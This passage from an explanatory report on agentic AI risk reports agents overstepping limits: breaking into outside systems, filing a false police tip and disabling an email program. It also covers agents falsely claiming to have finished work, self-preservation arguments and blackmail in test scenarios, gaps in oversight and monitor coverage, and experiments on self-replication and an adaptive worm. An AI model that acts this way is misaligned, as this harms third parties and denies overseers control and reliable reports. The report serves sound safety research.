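The AISI and Anthropic figures show how much p can vary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about 21%. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or 0.004%. The rates differ by a factor of about 5,000, though they are not strictly comparable, because the models, tasks and definitions of harm differed and Anthropic's search missed at least one case. Even so, an estimate of p from a large set of ordinary runs could be wrong by orders of magnitude for a hard task with open internet access.

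### Harm from less independent agents

An agent can cause trouble without being very capable. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

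Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms. The relevant dimensions were directness and underspecification, and the run required hardly any planning. The harm was slight because the police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

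This was one of several kinds of unintended action reported in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a flaw to run commands on an outside server and worked around restrictions on data behind a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact of the cases it has found so far as minimal. That is partly because of the spam filter, since a false tip could have been much more serious if an officer had acted on it.

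*Agents of Chaos* gives the clearest evidence that a system with wide access can do harm without much independence. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

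The agents could wake themselves every half hour and continue with a project, but they almost always waited for detailed instructions, even when their owners told them to act on their own. Shapira and colleagues place them at L2 on another researcher's scale of autonomy, which runs from L0 to L5. An agent at L2 can carry out well-defined tasks but cannot reliably recognise when something is beyond it.

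The agents still did a good deal of damage. They obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and got stuck in loops that used up resources. One had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its entire email program. Some agents reported that they had finished a job when they had not, for instance claiming to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

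The harm stayed inside the laboratory. The researchers were looking for examples of failure, so the study shows what can happen but not how often. It also recorded unsuccessful attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help fake an email. But unlike the cybersecurity tests, it used ordinary models in a framework that anyone can download, and most of the failures required only access and a bad judgement.

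### Seeking resources and avoiding shutdown

During the Hugging Face incident, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group. This resembles an old prediction. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The argument has three steps:

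1. A goal-directed system chooses actions according to how well they serve its goal.
2. For most long-range goals, more money, computing power and access make success more likely, and being switched off makes it less likely.
3. The system therefore has a reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off, unless its goal or training gives it a stronger reason not to.

An AI system can try to keep itself running even if nobody programmed it to. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot, which cannot win games while it is switched off. Goals of this kind are called instrumental because they help achieve other goals.

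A system can gain much more from resisting shutdown when its goal takes longer to achieve. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each hour that somebody switches the system off before it finishes. Preventing this would raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points on a one-hour task, but by up to 63 points on a 1,000-hour task. If resisting shutdown has any downside, such as a risk of being caught, it will rarely be worthwhile on short tasks.

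Critics have disputed each step of the argument. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI can do very advanced work as a collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. The argument would not apply to such services because they would have no long-range goal. This is a good reason to build AI that way, but many companies are now building agents that work for days.

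J. Dmitri Gallow tested the second and third steps with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that a rational system with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep its options open, but would have no general tendency to acquire resources. He concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of a catastrophe. Real systems don't have random desires, however. People give them goals such as making money or passing difficult tests, for which resources are nearly always useful.

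Another objection is that a language model may behave this way because its training text describes such behaviour. Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions, including blackmail, in fictional test scenarios. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer do it. If this explanation is right, better training could remove the behaviour, but if the behaviour follows from pursuing long-range goals, it is likely to come back as agents take on longer tasks.

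The incidents of 2026 fit a modest version of the argument. Mythos 5 sought resources as a means to an end when it tried several ways to get money for a phone number it needed for its task. But some of the Hugging Face agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scoring program, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Neither case looks like an urge to survive. The theory can explain the sacrifices, since it treats survival only as a means, but they show that we cannot assume an agent will protect itself.

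Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* draws the same conclusion about both companies' models. The evidence so far supports the prediction that agents will seek access and money when a hard task seems to require them. There is much less evidence that agents seek power for its own sake or after the task ends.

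### Why the reported harm was small

The losses were modest given what these agents could do, and they may have happened partly because the tests had removed many of the usual protections. OpenAI later found that the research model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. Anthropic says that the filters on a model it has released would have blocked its three main incidents. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters. In the estimate, normal conditions would have lowered both the chance of a harmful action and the share of harmful actions that got through.

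This is a strong reason not to apply the rates from these tests to commercial products. It is less reassuring about the companies, because they routinely run their most capable models this way before release. It also does not explain the failures in *Agents of Chaos*.

Luck and other people's precautions also limited the harm. A volunteer read the code carefully, and a spam filter caught the tip. The agents were looking for answers to a test, so they had no reason to destroy the systems they entered. Someone who wanted to do damage could have done much more with the same access.

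Reported harm also depends on who was looking, and when:

| Case | Dimension of agency that mattered most | How people found it | Time until they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Persistence, amplified by communication | Hugging Face's own detection, then an alert at OpenAI | About five days at Hugging Face, eight at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four cases | Long-term planning towards an underspecified goal | A search of old transcripts | Up to seven months |
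| False police tip | Directness and underspecification | Anthropic's checks on its own models | About two months |
| AISI's test | Persistence, with open internet access | An alert about unusual data leaving the system | Up to three days |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Wide access | Researchers provoking failures | Researchers were present |

Anthropic tried to contact the organisations in its first three cases. It reached two, and neither had noticed the break-in. The public learned of these cases because Anthropic keeps complete records and chose to search them. A small business that runs an agent is unlikely to do either. The lack of reported disasters in ordinary use is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if most victims knew what had happened to them.

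The direct losses also leave out the cost of the response. OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed its largest planned run, which it says came at significant cost. The pause and delay may well have cost more than the damage to the servers.

### Where agency matters less

The context in which a system operates can affect how much harm it does more than its agency does. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes when it had 212 to fill. The US Securities and Exchange Commission put the loss at more than $460 million, far more than any loss reported from the agent incidents of 2026. The software had no long-range goals and did no planning, but it could cause a loss that large because it was fast, connected directly to the market and handling large sums of money.

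Knight Capital's software scores very low on most scales of agency, so an assessor who looked only at its level would have missed the danger. The estimate captures more of that danger because the number of actions per hour and the average loss both depend on the setting. Speed, access and irreversibility are dangerous in any automated system, but planning, persistence and vague goals add the ability to reach places that nobody connected the system to. Knight's software could lose money only in the market where it traded, whereas Mythos 5 started in a test environment and ended up inside a security company.

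Some kinds of agency can reduce harm. On the scale Shapira and colleagues use, an agent one step above theirs would recognise when a situation exceeded its competence and hand control to a person. That agent would be more autonomous than one that disables its email program to keep a secret, and probably safer.

Agents also do useful work, which an estimate of harm leaves out. If C saves the research group $1,000 worth of time each week, that benefit far exceeds its expected harm of $16. D's work would have to be worth more than $6,720 a week to outweigh its expected harm, and the group would also have to survive the rare $5 million error. A large company might accept that risk if D were valuable enough, but a small research group probably should not, even if D's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm.

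## Estimating how much a human overseer can catch

The harm estimates for B, C and D used invented figures of 10%, 40% and 80% for the share of harmful actions that nobody catches in time. To catch a harmful action, an overseer must see it, understand it, judge whether it is acceptable, act in time, and have a way to stop or undo it. An assessor has to consider all of these requirements to replace the invented figures with better ones.

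If any of these five steps fails, the harm gets through, so the overseer's overall chance of catching it is the product of the chances of success at each step. An overseer who succeeds at each step 90% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, catches 59% of harmful actions. At 70% per step, the figure drops to 17%. A company that only improves its logs may therefore gain very little if its staff have no quick way to stop the agent.

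### What more agency does to each part

An agent's actions become harder to follow as it takes more steps without reporting to anyone. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what a conscientious overseer would have to follow, including the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other programs. This material is long and dense, arrives fast, and is spread across several components that can change or disappear.

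A reviewer may see that an agent wants to delete a folder without understanding what the folder contains or why the agent considers it unnecessary. What the agent says may not help, since some agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported finishing jobs they had not finished. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) count success as verifiable only if someone can check it with evidence from outside the model's own report. They suggest that a narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests and a record of changes may be easier to verify than a stronger general-purpose agent that operates someone's account through the screen.

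Even a clear action can be hard to judge in isolation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and meetings. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a clash. But over a week it turns down a disproportionate number of students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern but couldn't see it in any single refusal.

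Noticing a problem quickly doesn't guarantee stopping it quickly. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, long enough for an agent as fast as C to take 500 actions. Even this response was quick compared with the two months Anthropic took to discover the false police tip.

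The overseer also needs a working way to intervene. Zhu and Cai warn that a takeover button doesn't prove that the overseer has effective control. The person who presses it may not know what the agent was in the middle of doing, and stopping the agent won't recall an email it has already sent. An agent with accounts on several outside services can leave much more to undo than one that edits a single file.

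### The reviewer's time budget

Suppose an agent takes 120 actions an hour and a reviewer needs one minute for each. The reviewer gets through 60 and leaves half unreviewed. With five such agents there are 600 actions an hour, and the reviewer covers 10% of them. A reviewer who spots 80% of the errors in the actions they examine then catches 8% of all errors:

share caught = (reviews per hour ÷ actions per hour) × share of errors spotted

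| Agents | Actions per hour | Share reviewed | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at half speed | 60 | 100% | 80% |
| One | 120 | 50% | 40% |
| Five | 600 | 10% | 8% |
| Twenty | 2,400 | 2.5% | 2% |

This assumes that the reviewer never takes a break, can stop every error they spot, and picks actions at random. A faster model lowers the share even if it makes no more errors per action. The company could restore the 80% for five agents by hiring ten reviewers, but paying two people to watch each agent would usually defeat the purpose of having agents.

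The reviewer could also skim all 600 actions at six seconds each, which would be an improvement if they still spotted more than 8% of the errors. That would depend on the kind of error. A payment to the wrong country might stand out in six seconds, but a subtle fault in a program would not.

The best way to catch more harm is to review the riskiest actions. If the riskiest 10% of actions account for 90% of the expected harm, and the reviewer can tell which ones they are, the reviewer catches 72% of the harm in the same hour instead of 8%. Oversight capacity therefore depends less on the number of actions than on whether anyone can predict which ones will cause harm.

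### Approval fatigue

The 80% figure is probably optimistic for someone who has been approving requests all day. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of Claude Code accept 93% of its requests for approval, and constant clicking leads to approval fatigue.

A careful reviewer would accept nearly every action if nearly every action were harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself show fatigue. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as assumed in the previous section, a reviewer who checks 60 an hour would meet a harmful one about every 167 hours, or once in four working weeks, and few people stay alert for something that rare. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often, which could also reflect either fatigue or mostly harmless actions, but they interrupt more often too, which suggests that at least some are still watching.

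Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to measure directly what share the reviewer catches. The planted errors also keep the reviewer in practice when harmful actions would otherwise appear only once a month. It is a warning sign if a reviewer spends no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge staff performance.

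User fatigue could also affect how agents are trained. Developers often train and evaluate models on signals from users, including approval. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed plans, training could favour agents that produce such plans, which would be even easier to approve without reading. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but do not show that it has happened.

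### What older automation did to its operators

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a problem with human supervision of automated systems such as industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for failures and step in. But an operator who no longer does the work loses the skill to do it and the feel for what the plant is doing. As the automation improves and failures become rarer, the operator becomes less prepared to handle them.

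Later experiments largely support this. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 of them in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved performance on routine work, but when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it did worse. This was most likely to happen when a system went from analysing information to choosing what to do. That is roughly the step from a chatbot that summarises the options to an agent that picks one, although the experiments predate language-model agents.

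Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the very abilities that oversight requires, such as critical judgement and knowledge of the work. Their evidence comes from three kinds of system:

| Source of the evidence | What researchers or users reported | How directly it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Others described reviewing agents' work as stultifying. | Directly, but much of it is self-report |
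| Chatbots and writing tools | People took fluent prose or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Essay writers who used a language model had reduced brain connectivity. | Partly, since these systems took no actions |
| Older automation | Operators lost skills, vigilance and awareness of the situation. | By analogy |

The evidence from agents supports the claim that people take shortcuts when overseeing agents. The claim that months of oversight erode a person's skills rests mainly on the other two kinds of evidence. That claim is plausible, because a developer who stops writing code gets less practice whatever tool writes it instead. But nobody knows how large the effect is for agents, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on it.

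Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect oversight to be harder, but they don't show that practice won't help.

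### When the system is more capable than its overseer

An overseer with unlimited time could still fail because the system is better at the task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having language models of different strengths play games against each other. One side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it:

- In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify a secret enemy among the players.
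- In Debate, a judge had to decide which of two debaters was right.
- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looked for hidden malicious behaviour in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tried to prevent a fictional AI from escaping its company, while a third model narrated events and decided who won.

Engels and colleagues measured general capability with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They then estimated how skill at each game rises with general capability, separately for overseers and for the systems they oversee.

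They used these estimates to study a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. More links make each gap smaller, but oversight has to succeed at every link. Three links that each succeed 80% of the time give a 51% chance overall. For a total gap of 400 points, with the best number of links for each game, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 9.4% in Wargames, 10% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. The chance of success generally fell further as the gap grew.

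However, in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general capability than their opponents did. Stronger models were no better than weaker ones at winning debates or escaping in the wargame, so a better overseer would have helped a lot. The exception was Backdoor Code, where stronger attackers did better, but only because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to detect.

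These percentages don't estimate how often a human would catch a real agent, because the overseers were AI models, the researchers told the other side to deceive them, and the games were much simpler than real work. Ordinary agents also make most of their mistakes without trying to hide anything. The study varied capability rather than agency. A stronger model widens the capability gap between model and overseer even in a plain chat window, while giving an agent more tools doesn't change that gap. The results mostly concern whether overseers can understand and judge what they see, which is a separate limit from how much the time budget lets them see.

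### Setting limits before the run

People can keep oversight from declining by changing what they review and when. Baum and colleagues argue that reacting to an agent's actions cannot work well, because approving each one removes the benefit of having an agent, and looking only at overall results comes too late. They propose adding anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets out in advance what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values matter when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand control back. After each run, the person reads the record and revises the instructions.

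The research leader might require the agent that manages her correspondence to ask her before declining a third student in the same week. This rule addresses a pattern of refusals that she would miss if she reviewed each one separately. It also lets her think at her own pace, and it works equally well whether the agent takes 20 actions an hour or 2,000.

She now depends on her own foresight and on the software that enforces the rule. Baum and colleagues identify four ways the arrangement can fail: the person may leave something out, the system may not turn the instructions into a form the agent can use, the agent may not follow them, or nobody may read the records. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests relied on such a limit, a block on internet access that turned out not to be in place. A written but untested limit may be worse than none if people stop watching because of it.

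Baum and colleagues take seriously the danger that documented rules and regular inspections can satisfy an auditor, or a legal duty of oversight, without changing anything the agent does. They doubt that current systems reliably do what anticipatory oversight requires, and conclude that companies should postpone high-risk uses of agents until the systems do. This standard is demanding, but it avoids treating instructions as control merely because they exist.

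### Reviewing only what cannot be undone

Another option is to let an agent take reversible actions freely and save human attention for the rest. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's study of everyday use, five agents together taking 600 actions an hour would take about five irreversible ones. A reviewer could spend five minutes on each and have more than half the hour left to sample the reversible ones.

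Claude Code's automatic mode applies a similar rule. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check, because version control lets someone review the changes later. Commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go through further checks.

This restores careful review where mistakes do the most harm, but only if someone sorts the actions correctly. Editing a price list looks reversible, but another program may read the new prices and send out a thousand invoices before anyone corrects them. A deletion is irreversible in practice if the company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers the deletion after 60. A person can easily reverse one bad edit, but not 5,000 that colleagues have since built on. An action should therefore count as reversible only if somebody will probably notice a mistake while it is still easy to fix.

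### Automated monitors

An AI monitor can examine every action, which no person can. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model decides whether to approve actions in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A fast filter flags anything suspicious for a slower check.

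Anthropic tested this monitor on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

False alarms use up human attention. If a person had to review every blocked action from five agents taking 600 actions an hour, the fast filter alone would produce about 51 false alarms an hour, enough to fill most of the reviewer's time. The full system would produce two or three. But the monitor normally sends a blocked action back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer approach, and calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

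The monitor caught 83% of harmful actions, compared with the human reviewer's 8%, but the test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the test omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" has not necessarily agreed to let it delete anything permanently. Anthropic says the mode is much safer than turning approvals off, but does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

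Automated monitors can also search far more old records than people could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after an earlier search missed a case. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 4,000 working years to read them all. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is useful evidence, but the filter checked for only one kind of warning sign, and a search of old records can only find harm that has already happened.

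A monitor helps only with the activity it covers. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If harmful actions were equally common in eligible and ineligible traffic, a monitor that caught 83% of the harmful actions it examined would catch 62% to 78% of all harmful actions. An agent that could tell which activity went unmonitored might lower that figure further.

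Monitoring also depends on records that the agent cannot alter. Rein notes that current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour and have left plenty of evidence in their logs. Future systems may be better at it, so Rein wants companies to protect the software that records and displays agents' actions as carefully as any other critical security system. The monitor's independence matters too, because two models from the same company may share blind spots, just as copies of one model do.

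Outsiders have trouble judging how well such monitoring works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, and reversible threats from irreversible ones. These distinctions are useful because an alert that arrives an hour later doesn't help against an irreversible act. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR the part of the report about models that might act against their developers' intentions.

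Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that Anthropic later announced for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Reviewers working on these terms can test the company's reasoning but cannot independently measure how much the monitoring misses. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews.

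### Better interfaces and working conditions

Reviewers can cover more if agents group their work for review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should complete a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. If this lets a reviewer check ten related actions in four minutes instead of ten, one person watching five agents covers 25% of their actions instead of 10%. Grouping also makes some patterns visible, such as ten refusals to ten students.

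Other suggestions slow the reviewer down on purpose. An interface might have reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't anchor theirs. At a high-stakes step, it might prompt them to say what evidence would change their mind. Both would take up reviewers' limited time, so they make most sense for the few actions that matter most. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that wants satisfied customers may be slow to add these features.

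A reviewer who reviews actions in groups depends on the person or system that writes the summary. If the agent summarizes its own work, the reviewer may approve a plausible account of something that did not happen. Someone should regularly compare the summaries with the raw logs.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better tools will be enough, because even the clearest screen doesn't help an exhausted person. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and separating the job of overseeing an agent from the job that benefits from its output. These measures come from research on human attention and older automation, and the paper does not test them on people who oversee agents. The measures would also take up working hours, which reduces the savings that made the agents attractive.

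### Control over actions and control over outcomes

Once agents act faster than people can read, the share of actions that a person examines has to fall unless the company hires more reviewers. People can still keep control by limiting what the agents are able to do. Suppose five agents would together make ten mistaken purchases in a month, each costing $1,000. A reviewer who catches 8% of mistakes leaves an expected loss of $9,200. If the company instead gives the agents a payment card that declines any purchase over $100 and stops at $1,000 a month, the loss cannot exceed $1,000, even if nobody reviews the purchases.

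In the formula H × (1 − c), the reviewer raises c, the share of harm that people catch, while the card lowers H, the harm that would occur if nobody stepped in. Someone who counted only the actions people reviewed would wrongly conclude that the company with the card had no oversight. The same count could also overstate oversight, since the research leader could approve every refusal her agent proposed while her students went without supervision.

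Zhu and Cai recommend letting an agent do more only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely. This standard emphasizes outcomes, so a fast coding agent with good tests and backups can be under better control than a slow one without them. Outcomes are much harder to control when the harm is irreversible, takes a form nobody predicted, or looks like success.

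The research group that runs D could control its spending with a card like this one and prevent unwanted emails by requiring approval for each. Neither would help if D misunderstood a field and left out an important line of research. The error would trigger no alert, and the finished review might read very well. To catch it, someone in the group would have to know the subject and read some of the papers.

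## Testing whether a system can copy and support itself

D can start copies of itself only because the research group pays for the machines they run on. If the group closes D's accounts, D and its copies stop. A system at the far end of the scale would keep running after everyone had stopped supporting it, and a spending cap or an off switch would no longer stop it. AISI considers it essential to detect the abilities needed for this early, because uncontrolled replication may be especially hard to reverse.

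### What independence requires

Researchers call the combination of abilities autonomous replication and adaptation. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe it as a model deploying and spreading itself without human control. It is easier to test as five separate conditions, all of which the system must meet without human help:

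1. It sets up a working copy of itself on another machine.
2. The copy can do the same.
3. It obtains the computing power and money it needs to keep running.
4. It persists for weeks or months, through crashes, changed passwords and attempts to remove it.
5. It adapts to obstacles that nobody prepared it for, such as an unfamiliar device or a closed account.

A system can meet some of these conditions and fail the rest. Ordinary computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, have met the first two for decades without any AI. A trading program that covered its own server costs would meet the third, even if it never copied itself.

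To copy itself, a language-model agent has to copy its harness, its prompt and its weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The weights are by far the largest part. For one mid-sized model they come to about 119 gigabytes, and the new machine needs enough memory to run them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the weights of a closed model such as Claude stay on servers the developer controls, and an agent running on such a model normally cannot read them.

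Leaving a test environment is therefore very different from operating independently. The agents that reached outside systems in 2026 acted on other people's computers, but their models still ran where the testers had put them.

### Early tests of separate steps

Kinniment and others at the group now called METR set the pattern for these tests in 2023 with *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks related to obtaining resources, copying themselves and adapting. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on harder ones. The researchers warned that their tests could not rule out agents succeeding in the near future.

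In 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported much higher scores on a narrower task. Agents built on two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The commentary *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* points out that neither model was among the most capable of its time, and criticises the study's statistics and the simplicity of its task. In a 2025 follow-up, Pan and colleagues reported 70% for a smaller model that had direct access to the machine it copied itself to. When there are no obstacles, copying mostly means installing software, which a middling model could already do.

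In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI tested a broader set of abilities. *RepliBench* divides replication into obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, setting up copies, and keeping them running for long periods. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread, and take weights from behind simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and other businesses run on new customers, and to set up agents that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

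The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. These scores are easy to overrate. They count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent and the model succeeds with probability p on each, then:

chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

The chance of at least one success in ten tries reaches 50% when p, the chance of success on each try, is only 6.7%. If a system needed one success in each of the four areas and had a 6.7% chance per try, it would get through all four at the first attempt about once in 50,000 times. With ten tries in each area, it would get through about 6% of the time. Which figure is closer to reality depends on whether a failed try makes later ones less likely to succeed. A model can reinstall a program many times, but a bank that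 rejects a false identity may block the next application too.

*SOCK* (2025) also scored tasks one by one. Eight models worked in a controlled command line, and 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task succeeded (65%). Both efficiency and raw capability affected the results. Such scores help find a model's weakest step, which might be the one that keeps it from replicating, but they don't show whether the model can carry out all the steps in a row.

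### Breaking in and copying in one run

By 2026, researchers were testing the steps together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 runs at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers told an agent to break into a named server and install a complete model and its harness there. The server ran a web application with one planted flaw and had none of the defences a company would normally use, such as a firewall for web traffic or intrusion detection. A run counted as a success only if the new model answered requests.

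The success rate was 6% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed nine months later. Palisade's records of how far each run got show where the improvement came from:

| | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Started the model | Model answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
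| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

Opus 4 already took over the server every time, so Opus 4.6 gained only in the later steps of moving a very large file and getting the model to run. With samples of this size, the true success rates could plausibly be from 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and from 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, so chance cannot explain the rise. OpenAI's models improved too, from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.

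These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring capability, since a determined user can often reword a request until the model accepts it. An estimate of what the models did when asked should include the refusals in the total. Including them lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 to about 72% and the figure for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time, to 15%.

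A more basic problem is that the Claude and GPT agents did not copy themselves. They had no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The 81% therefore measures how often Opus 4.6 could set up another company's model on a machine it had broken into, not how often it could replicate itself. The open-weight models did copy their own weights, but succeeded less often. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the runs it did not refuse, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models.

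Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and Palisade ended the run after the third copy. This shows that a model can copy itself and that its copies can do the same, at least when each has an easy target.

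One successful chain is not enough to estimate a success rate. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rates for the first, second and third copies were 19%, 9% and 6%, but the researchers started each stage from a copy that had already worked. At those rates, a chain of three copies would succeed roughly once in a thousand attempts if no stage could be retried.

Real servers would be harder to break into. Palisade's application stored the passwords for the whole server where an intruder could find them, which is rare. The agents also knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs, but they did not test this.

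Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own. The results fit that concern well. A criminal could supply the instruction, choose the targets and pay for the first machine, which would remove several obstacles that an unaided system would face.

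### A worm that plans its own attacks

Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so they stop spreading once people repair the flaws those attacks exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a prototype worm that used an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and household-type devices. After seven days with no human involvement, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. In two runs, the chain of copies was seven generations long.

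Only 44% of individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but the worm took over more than 70% of the machines because copies kept trying where others had failed. A low success rate per attempt is therefore not very reassuring if an attempt takes few resources and nobody notices the failures.

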